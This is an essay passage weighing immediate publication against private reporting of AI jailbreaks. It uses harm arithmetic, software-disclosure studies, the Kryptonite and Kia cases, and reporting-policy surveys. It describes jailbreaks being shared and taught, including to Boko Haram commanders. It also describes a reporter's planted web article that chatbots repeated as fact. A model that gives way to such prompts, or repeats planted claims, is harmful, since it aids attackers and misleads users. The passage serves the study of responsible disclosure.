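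The scale could also produce a misleadingly low score after publication has done harm. If a finder publishes the dangerous output as well as the prompt, and scanners and other tools start to include that output, the jailbreak then gives attackers little they can't get elsewhere. Its capability gain would fall even though publication had helped them. The score is therefore most useful before anyone publishes, and a finder should calculate it twice, once assuming the method stays private and once assuming it becomes public.

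Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomed the draft but warned that CVSS, the equivalent scale for software, had often misled people. CVSS measures how severe a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The same jailbreak could be trivial on a customer-service chatbot and disastrous on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter also argued that an independent body should own the scale, because model makers would otherwise grade flaws in their own products.

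### When publishing at once does less harm

Swire's model ranks effects only as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical". A simple sum makes the disagreement more exact. It needs four quantities:

- a is the harm per day while the method is private.
- b is the harm per day once the method is public.
- T0 is the number of days until a fix if the finder reports privately and stays silent.
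- T1 is the number of days until a fix if she publishes at once.

The private harm, a, may be above zero because other people may have found the flaw. According to TechTarget's *Everything You Need to Know About the Log4j Vulnerability*, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell as early as 1 December 2021, more than a week before it was widely known.

If the fix ends the harm, silence costs a × T0 and immediate publication costs b × T1. Publishing at once does less harm only if

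b × T1 < a × T0.

Publicity reduces total harm only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases the daily harm. If companies fix a public jailbreak ten times faster but attackers use it twenty times as often, the total harm doubles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 1 unit of harm per day, T0 is 200 days and T1 is 14 days. Silence then results in 200 units of harm. If publication raises the daily harm, b, to 10 units, publishing at once results in 140 units and is the better choice. If b is 100, publishing results in 1,400 units, seven times as much as silence. The two choices result in equal harm when b is a little over 14.

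Suppose the finder reports privately and sets a 45-day embargo. If the deadline leads the company to release a fix on day 45, the total harm is only 45 units. But if the company does nothing until she publishes and then takes 14 days to release a fix, the harm from publication is added to the 45 units.

| | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, no deadline | 200 | 200 |
| Immediate publication | 140 | 1,400 |
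| 45-day embargo, fix on day 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 45-day embargo, fix 14 days after publication | 185 | 1,445 |

The finder faces a difficult choice if there is still no fix on day 45. Staying silent until day 200 would add another 155 units of harm. If b is 10, publishing would add 140, so she should publish. If b is 100, it would add 1,400, so she should not. An automatic deadline therefore suits mild jailbreaks much better than dangerous ones. It may still be worth setting one for a dangerous jailbreak, because the company might meet it, but the finder should decide in advance what she will release if it doesn't.

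She could announce the failure on day 45 and withhold the prompt. Suppose the announcement reveals enough to double the daily harm to 2 units, and the company still takes 14 days to respond. The remaining harm is 28 units, far less than under either alternative. But if the company doesn't respond until day 200, the remaining harm is 310 units, twice what it would be if she stayed silent. The case for showing the failure but not the method therefore depends heavily on whether doing so puts as much pressure on the company as full publication would.

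None of these quantities is easy to measure. The invented figure of 200 days is plausible, since Project Zero recalled that many fixes took more than six months when it set no deadlines. For b, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks start sooner and spread further than limited disclosure did. For a jailbreak that might help someone make a biological weapon, both a and b would have to include a small chance of an enormous disaster, and nobody can estimate that chance well.

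The daily harm also changes over time. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites research by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits of a software flaw grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the exploits in the first 100 days happen in the first 25. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a quick fix after publication prevents less harm than a constant daily rate would suggest, because much of the harm happens early.

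Publication looks even worse if the fix is incomplete. Suppose a fix stops 99 percent of the harm. After a private report, it cuts daily harm from 1 unit to 0.01. If publication has raised daily harm to 100 units (b = 100), the same fix only brings it back to 1 unit, the level before publication.

If no fix is possible, T0 and T1 never end, and publication causes more harm than silence whenever b is greater than a. Over a year, silence would cause 365 units of harm, and publication would cause 3,650 if b is 10 or 36,500 if b is 100. Publication would cause less harm than silence only if it reduced harm in some other way, for example by persuading a company to withdraw a hosted model.

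Nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model. But if attackers can already remove its refusals cheaply, b may be only slightly higher than a. With b at 1.1, a year of publication would cause about 37 more units of harm than silence. A warning that stopped a few businesses from relying on the model's safeguards might justify that harm, although most of them could act on the warning without seeing the prompt. The extra harm should also shrink as better tools become available to everyone, as happened with Log4Shell.

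## Whether publicity makes companies fix flaws sooner

Publishing a jailbreak at once does less harm than reporting it privately only if publicity makes the company fix the flaw much faster. The evidence that it does is weaker than supporters of full disclosure generally assume, partly because "fix" can mean three different things.

A company can respond to a publicised jailbreak by blocking the published prompt, but a reworded version may still get through. It can also block all or much of the family of related prompts, as Anthropic tried to do with its new classifier for Fable 5. Or it can put more people and money into safeguards, so that it also deals faster with flaws nobody has publicised. Someone who retries a viral prompt and gets a refusal has evidence only that the company blocked that prompt.

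### Software patches before and after disclosure

In the best-known study of the question, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) looked at how quickly software makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. They concluded that disclosure speeds up patches. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the data they shared on flaws from 2001 to 2003.

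In the raw data, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, but that doesn't mean publicity slows companies down. According to the blog, people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first. A fairer test is to follow flaws that start out private and become public before there is a patch, and check whether a patch becomes more likely from that day on. Even this test can mislead, because a finder may publish after hearing that the patch is nearly ready, and the patch would then have come quickly anyway.

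The blog used a Cox model to adjust for severity and other differences. It reported that patches took 35 percent longer after private disclosure, and 63 percent longer in a revised version of the model. This reading appears to be backwards, because a Cox model estimates the chance that a patch arrives on a given day if it has not arrived yet. A positive number for private disclosure therefore means that patches come sooner.

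The effect also changes from year to year. The blog's first set of coefficients implies that a private flaw of average severity was nearly three times as likely as a public one to be patched on a given day in 2001, about 40 percent more likely in 2002, and about 30 percent less likely in 2003. The blog called that model's quality "very poor", so it can't overturn what Arora and his colleagues concluded, but it does show how much the answer depends on which flaws someone compares. The data are also more than twenty years old.

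### Fix times under a deadline

Google's Project Zero has much newer figures, though they concern the threat of publicity rather than publicity itself. Willis (2020) wrote that after five years of 90-day deadlines, makers were fixing flaws "faster than ever".

Schoen (2022) reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed both its deadline and the 14-day extension in 2021, compared with an average of nine a year in 2019 and 2020.

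| Maker | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 15 |
| All others | 63 | 29 |
| Overall | 67 | 52 |

If Project Zero had sent its reports to the same mix of makers in 2021 as in 2019, the average time to fix a flaw in 2021 would still have been about 53 days, so the change in mix doesn't explain the drop. But about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the "all others" group, and Schoen warned that the team may have been studying different products in that group. The big companies improved only modestly, and Google got slightly slower.

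These figures are weak evidence that the deadline caused the improvement. Every flaw in the table had a 90-day deadline, so there is no comparison group, and the deadline did not change between 2019 and 2021. Project Zero gives a better comparison in its FAQ. One company responded 40 percent faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates. Keeping the product the same removes one source of error, but a lot else can change at a company in seven years, and Project Zero chose which examples to mention.

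Project Zero says some makers have put its reports ahead of reports from people who set no deadline. This side effect is the strongest sign that the threat of publication changes makers' behaviour, but it also means that makers may fix the flaws Project Zero reports sooner partly by delaying fixes for others, which could be worse. A fast average fix time for one team's reports therefore doesn't show that users are safer overall. Project Zero responds that more researchers should set deadlines, so that makers have to rank flaws by how much damage they could do.

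Companies sometimes miss disclosure deadlines, and Google is no exception. As of its 3 November update, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, showed 57 fixes for flaws reported in 2026. The fixes took 48 days on average, and 54 of them came within 90 days. That average is probably a little low because it leaves out 44 newer reports that were still open. Another six flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of the six were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two of those five had been waiting since 17 March. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* includes three flaws in a component called BigWave that each took about 200 days to fix.

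None of these averages is much help in estimating how long a chatbot fix should take. For 75 flaws in web browsers, Schoen could measure the writing and release of patches separately. Writing a patch took about 9 days on average, and getting it into a version that people could install took another 37. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can skip most of the release stage. But developing the fix may take much longer, because jailbreaks, unlike browser flaws, seldom come from a specific error that a patch can remove.

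### The Kryptonite bicycle lock

In September 2004, cyclists learned from online videos that the plastic barrel of a cheap pen could open many Kryptonite bicycle locks within seconds. The vulnerable locks used a round, tubular key. Kryptonite was known for making some of the strongest bicycle locks on sale. It guaranteed up to $3,500 to anyone whose bicycle was stolen while locked with one, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004).

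John Stuart Clark, a journalist, had described the trick twelve years earlier, in the British magazine *New Cyclist* in 1992, with help from a bicycle thief in Nottingham. The Messenger Institute for Media Accuracy's *Vulnerability of Bike Locks Known Since 1992!* (2004) quotes an internet post from November 1992 warning that the trick worked on all Kryptonite models. The BBC covered it too. But according to BikeBiz's *Kryptonite lock replacements to ship to public before dealers*, the publicity soon died down and lock makers kept selling tubular locks.

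The company moved much faster in 2004. A thread about the trick began on a cycling forum on 12 September, and within a week people had read it 340,000 times and about half a million had downloaded the videos. Kryptonite issued its first statement on 16 September. The next day it offered free upgrades, but only for certain locks bought since September 2002 (CNN/Money, *Kryptonite scrambles to find solution*, 2004). On 22 September it replaced that offer with a free exchange for any of its tubular locks. In *Interview with Kryptonite's General Manager from The Boston Globe* (Kerber, 2005), general manager Steve Down said that asking customers which model they had and when they bought it would have been too confusing.

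Kryptonite's lock exchange cost about $10 million. The company's spokeswoman, Donna Tocci, said in a comment under BikePortland's *Answers from Kryptonite* (2006) that it had replaced more than 380,000 locks for distributors, shops and cyclists. Kryptonite closed the programme after 15 months. At least one owner who found his keys too late complained that the company had turned him away.

BikeBiz's interview *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging* is good evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a fix. The interviewer asked Down whether Kryptonite would have acted as fast if the cyclist had sent it the video privately. Down said it would still have brought out new locks as soon as possible, but admitted that the forum post "made us do things quicker".

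Kryptonite had already planned to give its 2005 locks a different mechanism and ship them in January. After the videos, it asked its suppliers to hurry and flew the new locks in so that the first ones could reach customers in October. The publicity therefore sped up a fix that was already planned by about three months. It probably made a bigger difference to people who already owned a tubular lock, since the new locks would not have helped them without the exchange.

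The Kryptonite case doesn't show what would have happened without the videos, or which kind of pressure mattered most. A lawyer filed a class action in California the same week the company announced the full exchange, and the theft guarantee made it expensive to leave bad locks in use. Kryptonite was also unusually exposed because most of the outcry came from the United States and Canada, its biggest markets.

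People also remember the case because the company gave in. Publicity about the same trick reached a national broadcaster in 1992, but nothing changed. Down said the managers in 2004 hadn't known about it. If both episodes count, publicity worked once in two attempts. Nobody knows how many similar warnings were ignored and forgotten.

Most other makers of vulnerable locks did much less than Kryptonite. Master Lock announced an upgrade programme at the start of October, but it was more restrictive. Down complained that most of his competitors "ducked down and got clean away". A jailbreak video could have the same uneven effect. If the title mentions ChatGPT, OpenAI has a strong reason to respond, while other companies whose chatbots have the same flaw may be able to keep quiet.

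### How long public jailbreaks keep working

Early public jailbreaks seem to have lasted for months, which suggests that publicity did not reliably lead AI companies to fix whole classes of jailbreak. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and grouped them by how many character changes it would take to turn one into another. About 91 percent of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. The larger groups spread further, across seven sources and 24 user accounts over 208 days.

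The 208-day figure measures how long people kept sharing versions of a prompt, not how long any one version worked. The two are probably related, because people have little reason to keep rewriting a prompt that always fails. But the rewriting might also mean that companies were blocking individual prompts and users were finding ways around each block. In that case, publicity led companies to block many prompts without producing a lasting fix.

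*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used a somewhat better signal, the votes on Jailbreak Chat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working could lose votes. Votes are still a poor substitute for tests, because someone who has moved on to a newer prompt is unlikely to correct an old vote.

Both studies describe chatbots that companies have since replaced. More recent evidence suggests that techniques can outlast individual models. For example, 0DIN said that 11 old techniques still worked on Fable 5. This counts against the idea that publicity leads companies to fix whole classes of jailbreaks, though it doesn't show how long a particular published prompt keeps working.

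A useful test would take a set of jailbreak prompts on the day they became public and run them weekly against named versions of the main chatbots. It would include reworded copies, to show whether a company had fixed the whole class of jailbreak or only blocked the original prompt. It would also need a second set of similar prompts that the finders had reported privately, to separate the effect of publicity from improvements the company was making to its safeguards anyway.

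### The BBC reporter's false claim

In February 2026, the BBC's Thomas Germain got chatbots to repeat a claim he had invented, as he described in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, in which he ranked himself first and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the claim, though Claude reportedly was not.

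This was not a jailbreak, because Germain didn't need to get past any refusals. The chatbots searched the web and relied on what they found. The person at risk was the user, as with prompt injection. The aftermath is still relevant here, because this is a recent case in which a major news organisation published a method anyone could copy.

The early signs were mixed. On 24 February, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on Google's AI summaries. A day later, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and his article as a deliberate fake.

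Grok's apparent correction doesn't show that anyone fixed anything. By then, many articles about the hoax were online, and a chatbot that searches the web could have found the truth in them as easily as the others had found the false claim. There is also no sign that Grok had ever accepted the claim. Publicity can therefore improve a chatbot's answers about one test case without fixing the underlying weakness. To find out whether a company had changed how its chatbot chooses sources, someone would have to plant a new false claim on another subject and see whether the chatbot repeated it.

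### Whether a private deadline is as fast

Some of the speed that people credit to publicity may be possible without publishing the method. Companies now fix the flaws Project Zero reports in about 48 days on average, with no technical details released in the meantime. Suppose a jailbreak is fixed 14 days after someone posts it on YouTube (an invented figure). If a private report would take 48 days to produce a fix, posting the jailbreak does less harm only if it multiplies the daily harm by less than about 3.4. If the private report would take 200 days, the limit is about 14. A prompt that anyone can copy could easily exceed that limit.

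The deadline has to be credible, though. Schoen thought Project Zero's reports might get faster treatment than other people's because companies trust the team's work and know it will publish. By July 2025 the team had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch. A video maker reporting her first jailbreak has no such record, although a large audience might partly make up for that.

Established AI testers don't get the same treatment either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular report. Anthropic has a fairly open channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with computer attacks, but a much more restrictive one for chemical and biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure,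 since the US government had intervened over the model's cyber abilities. If they are right, pressure changed the company's priorities only on the subject that had attracted attention, and it came from a government rather than from viewers.

Someone who finds a flaw could add some public pressure to a private report by announcing that the report exists, as Willis and his team have done since 2025. Fixes took an average of 48 days in 2026, down from 61 days in 2019 to 2021, but the companies, products and tools have all changed too much to attribute the improvement to the announcements.

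Kryptonite's experience suggests that announcing a flaw may have less effect than fully demonstrating it. Leah Shahum, who ran the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, assumed the pen trick was a hoax until she and her colleagues opened their own locks with it. Charlie McCormick, a bicycle shop owner in Washington, also didn't believe it until he tried it. His shop then took every tubular lock off the shelves until it knew which ones were safe. Neither could have checked the claim from a video that hid the method, and Kryptonite might have found it easier to delay a fix.

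Whoever found the trick could have shown it privately to a few dozen shops and cycling groups, who could then have pressed Kryptonite themselves. That might not have been enough, since BikeBiz attributed the exchange programme to a consumer backlash. For a jailbreak, the equivalent of the shops would be the businesses that pay to build products on the model. They can test a prompt themselves and threaten to switch to a competitor if the company doesn't fix the problem. It is less clear how an unknown video maker would persuade them to look at the prompt.

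## Whether publicity spreads attacks

Thieves could watch the Kryptonite videos as easily as shop owners could. Anyone who publishes a method risks teaching it to people who will misuse it, and the harm depends on how many of them do. Researchers have tried to measure this for software flaws, but their headline figures are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Attacks on decoy computers

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers connected to the internet. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these machines, so attacks were easy to identify. The researchers chose 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only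 44 of them.

On average, each decoy received 0.55 attacks a day on a flaw that was still secret, 0.45 on one that was public but had no patch, and 0.07 on one with a patch. Those averages compare different flaws, so Arora and colleagues also looked at how attacks changed from one period to the next, and concluded that publication added 0.74 attacks a day.

The table behind that figure appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the printed averages gives about 0.27. Even that result depends on the first interval, when attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 a day to 0.11; without it, the effect is slightly below zero.

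A second method, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives an increase of 0.11 attacks per day after publication. Arora and colleagues considered it more robust, but they gave no margin of error for the 0.11. They also fitted a model that allows for the age of each flaw, but they describe its predictions in two ways that don't match. In one account, after a year a published flaw still attracts about 35 attacks per day, while in the other, publication raises attacks from about 5 per day to 5.2. The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular number.

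Its more useful finding is that when a flaw and its patch came out together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when the flaw came out alone. Attackers seem to have learned from the patches. A company that changes a chatbot on its own servers doesn't release a patch for attackers to study, although they can still probe the new version.

### What happens when a few attackers already know

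Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied flaws that attackers were using before the public knew about them. They used data from the security company Symantec on 11 million Windows computers in ordinary use. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public, then searched old download records for when each file first appeared.

Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. These attacks were mostly small, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting the flaws appeared each day. The researchers described this as an increase in attacks of up to 100,000-fold.

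This is strong evidence against a simple version of Hobbs and Dodd's argument about burglars. Some attackers already knew about each flaw, but a few attackers knowing is very different from all of them knowing. Even a hundredfold increase in attacks would be hard to offset with a faster fix.

The 100,000-fold figure is the top of the range, though, and it counts different files rather than victims. Criminals often repackage the same attack as a new file. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain so large an increase, but it probably explains part of the increase. Their method could also miss early attacks, because they could trace a file's history only if Symantec's antivirus later detected the file.

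The study covers all disclosures, including those that came with a patch, so it cannot separate the effect of publishing a method from the effect of announcing a fix. It also includes only flaws that someone was already exploiting. Disclosing a flaw that only its finder knows about could have a different effect.

### Full disclosure compared with limited disclosure

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared the two policies directly, using data from intrusion detectors at 960 firms that were clients of an American security company. The detectors raise an alert when they recognise an attack. In an early version of the study, published in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), they examined 1,201 flaws using alerts from 2006 and 2007. Some of the flaws had appeared on a public forum such as Bugtraq, while finders had reported the others privately through bodies such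 as CERT.

Attacks on the publicly posted flaws spread about 12 days sooner and reached slightly more firms, but the total number of attacks was about 3.6 percent lower. Ransbotham and Mitra also reported that full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack on any given day by 49.7 percent. But that figure is the raw coefficient from a Cox model, and exponentiating it, as is standard, gives an increase of about 64 percent (e^0.497 ≈ 1.64).

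The final paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure sped up attacks more when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. In their LSE post, the two researchers added that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They took this as a sign that firms had put defences in place sooner, since attackers move on when an attack stops working. They did not think their results showed that limited disclosure was better.

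However, the same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage. An attack may succeed against a firm with no defence but fail a month later, and both attempts count equally in a total of alerts. If, for example, full disclosure brought attacks forward by 12 days but defences by only 5, more attacks would succeed even if the total stayed the same.

All 960 firms were also paying for professional protection. Ransbotham and Mitra warned in their earlier chapter that attackers might turn to people without it, so full disclosure could be worse for those people. Most possible victims of a jailbreak, such as pensioners targeted by scams that a jailbroken chatbot helped to write, have no such protection.

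### Why published flaws may attract attacks anyway

All of these results are difficult to interpret because people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A researcher may publish a flaw because it affects a popular product, which is also a reason for criminals to attack it, or because attacks have already started. Matt Blaze went public about the master-key flaw partly because criminals seemed to know the details. In such cases, published flaws would attract more attacks than secret ones even if publication had no effect.

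Selection bias can also make publication look safer than it is. If people report the most dangerous flaws privately, as the Shape of Code blog suggested, the flaws they publish immediately will tend to be milder.

The security flaws that attackers exploit can be mostly different from those with available exploit code, meaning a working attack that others can run. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study with the security vendor Kenna, covered flaws that became public from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code was available for 6.5 percent of them, attackers exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent were in both groups.

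| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 6.5% | 20% |
| No public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.6% |

The last column follows from Cyentia's figures. Flaws with public exploit code were about eight times as likely to be exploited as those without. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. But people write exploit code mainly for flaws that are worth exploiting, so the code cannot account for the whole difference.

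In the same figures, about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers exploited had no public code, although Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* noted that many kinds of attack don't require any. Publishing an attack makes its use more likely, but four out of five flaws with public code showed no sign of exploitation.

Cyentia also tested whether early exploit code helps defenders. When the code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took 63 days to fix the flaw instead of 53. Those flaws might just have been harder to fix, but there is no sign that publishing the code made organisations fix them faster.

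Bilge and Dumitras followed the same flaws before and after publication, which keeps differences between flaws from skewing the comparison. Timing could still skew it, because disclosure often happens when someone notices an attack that may already have been growing. Companies that run chatbots could do better than any of these studies by counting how often a prompt appears in their records before and after someone posts it, and comparing those counts with the counts for prompts that stayed private.

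### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The closest precedent for a jailbreak video comes from a wave of car thefts. From about 2021, videos on TikTok and YouTube showed that people could start many Kia and Hyundai cars in the United States without the key, using a common household object. The cars had ordinary metal keys and no immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Teenagers stole cars, drove them recklessly and posted the footage, which showed other teenagers how easy it was.

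Insurance claims for stolen Kias and Hyundais rose to several times their earlier level within about two years. US road-safety regulators linked the craze to several deaths. Many of the thieves were too young to drive legally, and they usually stole the cars to drive rather than to sell.

Kia and Hyundai blamed social media and said that US law did not require immobilisers. Several cities sued, arguing that other carmakers had fitted immobilisers for years and that the two companies had saved money at the public's expense. The platforms removed some of the videos, but by then the method was widely known.

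Both sides identified a real cause. The companies had sold cars without immobilisers for about a decade before thefts took off, so the missing part cannot explain why thefts rose when they did. But people in Canada could watch the same videos, and Canada, which already required immobilisers, had no similar wave of thefts. The videos made thefts surge only where cars lacked immobilisers. Car theft in general was also rising in the United States then, so the videos did not cause every extra claim.

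In 2023 the makers began offering a free software update that stopped the trick from working on many of the cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, later found that cars with the update had substantially fewer theft claims than cars without it. But owners had to get the update installed, and some models could not take it. A thief who doesn't know a car has the update will still break the window, so Hyundai gave owners a window sticker to deter thieves.

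A hosted chatbot avoids most of these delays, but an open-weight model is closer to a car whose owner never visits the dealer.

The thefts also weaken Babak Javadi's defence of hobby lock picking, that criminals would rather use a crowbar than learn a skill. That was probably true of existing car thieves, but the videos gave a method to people who had not stolen cars before.

### What AI companies can see

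Chatbot makers publish reports on the criminals and state-backed hackers they catch using their products. In January 2025, Google reported that state-linked groups had tried publicly available jailbreak prompts on its Gemini chatbot, with little success, and had shown little interest in developing their own. This is direct evidence that serious attackers copy public jailbreaks, and that the prompts may no longer work by the time attackers try them.

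Later that year, Anthropic described a case with a different outcome. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in computer break-ins by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The pretext was ordinary, and the hackers could have found it in public discussions of jailbreaking or thought of it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but they don't say where the criminals got them.

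These reports are incomplete. A company can describe only the accounts it has caught, so a group whose jailbreak worked without raising suspicion will not appear. The company usually cannot see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. It also knows what a user typed but not where the user learned it, which matters most in deciding whether public demonstrations spread attacks. Each company also chooses which cases to publish and has a business incentive to report that its safeguards held.

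### Boko Haram's jailbreak training

Interviews can reveal some of what company records miss. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram uses AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she did 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said both main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives.

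The former members also said that jailbreaking reached them through foreign jihadists, who came to camps of the Islamic State's West African branch between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to write prompts and get past refusals. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers "used a projector to show how it works on a big screen," one former member told Juelich, as quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

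The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and gave further advice when a chatbot refused. Both factions then created their own AI units. Each unit had 5 to 20 people, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Ordinary fighters passed their questions to these units or to their commanders. When a company blocked an account, the users switched to another.

This is evidence that a violent group values jailbreaks enough to organise classes in them, but it is much weaker evidence that publicity spreads attacks. None of the accounts mentions Boko Haram learning from a YouTube video, and the trainers may have copied public prompts or worked out their own. A group with visiting instructors doesn't need a video, so a published method would make a bigger difference to a smaller group or an individual with nobody to ask.

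Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some of the questions were general enough that a chatbot might have answered them without a jailbreak. Former members credited AI with stronger explosives and with teaching them to send smaller units into battle, but they could not know what they would have achieved without it.

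One story suggests that their enthusiasm is a poor guide. The Decoder reported that the West African branch used AI to work out how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as characters in a film had done. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

The interviews cannot show how well today's safeguards would work. Juelich conducted them in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but the training they describe began in 2023, when jailbreaking was much easier. The prompts taught then may be useless now, though the habits of retrying, changing accounts and asking a trainer for help have probably stayed more useful.

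### Why some methods spread

Many known weaknesses lead to few attacks. In another chapter of the book that published Ransbotham and Mitra's early results, Florêncio and Herley, of Microsoft Research, asked why most internet users come to little harm despite reusing passwords and ignoring warnings. They concluded that an attack on millions of people must be profitable on average. An attacker who knows your dog's name might be able to get into your bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

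The Kia thefts spread because the conditions were the opposite. Copying the method took almost no skill, and vulnerable cars were parked on ordinary streets and went without a fix for a long time. Thieves also got an immediate reward from the drive and from the attention when they posted it. These four conditions are a reasonable guide to whether a jailbreak video will spread attacks, though one crime wave can't prove that they always matter equally.

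| | Skill to copy | Target | Fix | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia and Hyundai thefts | Almost none | Cars on the street | Years for many cars | A drive, and footage to post |
| The BB-gun role-play | Almost none | A chatbot is easy to reach, an armed robot is not | Possible at once if the company finds one | An amusing clip |
| A jailbreak that produces scams or malware | Little | Anyone online | As above for a hosted model, never for old copies of an open-weight one | Money |
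| A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions | Little to get the answer, much more to use it | Depends on materials and equipment | As above | None for most people |

Everyone who successfully copied the Kia theft videos had broken into a car, but most people who copy a jailbreak only want to see whether it works and perhaps post a screenshot. A jailbreak prompt could therefore spread very widely and do almost no harm.

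The number of views is a poor guide to the danger for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people watch a video, one in a thousand tries the prompt, and one in a thousand of those wants to hurt somebody, which leaves one dangerous person. That person gains nothing if the prompt only makes a chatbot rude, but even one such person may be too many if it produces instructions for a nerve agent.

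Jailbreaks that help with fraud or computer break-ins probably come closest to the Kia case. Many more people want money than want to make a nerve agent, and using a convincing scam message or working malware takes little further skill. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning suggests that criminals would adopt such a jailbreak quickly if it was cheaper than their existing methods and ignore it otherwise, however many people had seen the video.

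The person making the video controls some of these conditions. If she leaves out the prompt, viewers need more skill to repeat the attack, and if she waits for a good fix, most people who copy her will fail. Waiting matters more for a video than for a post on a mailing list, because a platform may keep recommending the video for months, and any new viewer could misuse it.

A presenter can also avoid rewarding imitation. People called the car thefts the "Kia Challenge", and each new clip prompted another. A presenter who asks viewers to try a jailbreak and post their best results sets up the same kind of contest. She could ask them to write to the company instead.

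## How AI companies take reports of jailbreaks

A viewer who wants to report a jailbreak to the company first has to find out where to send the report. Several chatbot makers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, and the highest-paying programmes that accept them require a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. It is hard to blame a video maker for going public without warning the company if nobody would have read a private report.

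### Reporting policies at 264 companies

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies taken from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each remaining company, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the standard file in which websites list a security contact, and ordinary search engines, then checked the company's own site.

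Of the companies studied, 96 (36 percent) had no apparent way to report a flaw. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than an email address.

The 36 percent figure overstates how many chatbot makers lack a channel for reports. Only 8 percent of the companies that provide AI models had none, compared with 68 percent of those that sell data science and machine-learning platforms, which few video makers would try to jailbreak.

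But a company can have a reporting channel and still reject reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 of the 264 companies had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
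| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

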